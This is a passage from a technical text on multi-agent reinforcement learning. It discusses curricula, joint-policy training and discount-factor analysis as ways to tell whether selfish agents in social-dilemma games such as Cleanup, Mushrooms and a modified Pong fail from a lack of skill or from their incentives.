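A curriculum tests whether selfish agents still fail after they have learned the necessary skills. It takes more training stages than a single run, but not necessarily more steps. Willis and colleagues' seven group sizes and nine reward settings, at 18 million steps each, add up to 288 million steps per seed, while one Cleanup run in *SocialJax* takes 300 million. Designing the curriculum is harder than running it, because the easier stages have to teach the right skill without changing the incentives of the final game. Agents may also keep a habit from an early stage that no longer benefits them, so the designer should check whether the habit survives further selfish training.

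Training one agent alone takes less compute and can show that the algorithm is able to learn the basic task, as Perolat and colleagues did for Harvest. It doesn't test skills that need a partner, such as mining gold or exchanging gifts. For those, a better test is to train a single policy that controls all the agents. Yasir and colleagues used one to show that their hunters' main difficulty was learning to hunt. However, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions, and seven have more than two million.

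Varying the discount factor can show whether a delayed benefit is too small to matter to the agents or too hard for them to detect. In the simplified Mushrooms calculation, suppose each generation of green mushrooms takes d steps to grow and get eaten. A green mushroom and all its descendants are then worth more than a red one if 1.2 × γᵈ is above 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 68 steps. If the real delay is 30 steps and agents still eat only red, they have failed to learn a behavior that would increase their own discounted return. If it is 100 steps, eating red is the right choice at that discount factor, and a designer who wants the agents to choose green has to raise it.

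The designer can do the first half of this check without further training by recording the rewards from a set of episodes and recalculating the returns with several discount factors. Retraining agents with a higher factor takes more compute and may not work. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to teach a selfish learner to cooperate in a version of Pong where a player gains 1 for scoring and the opponent loses 2. The threat of later retaliation would have deterred only a very patient learner, and their training algorithm became unstable at that level of patience.
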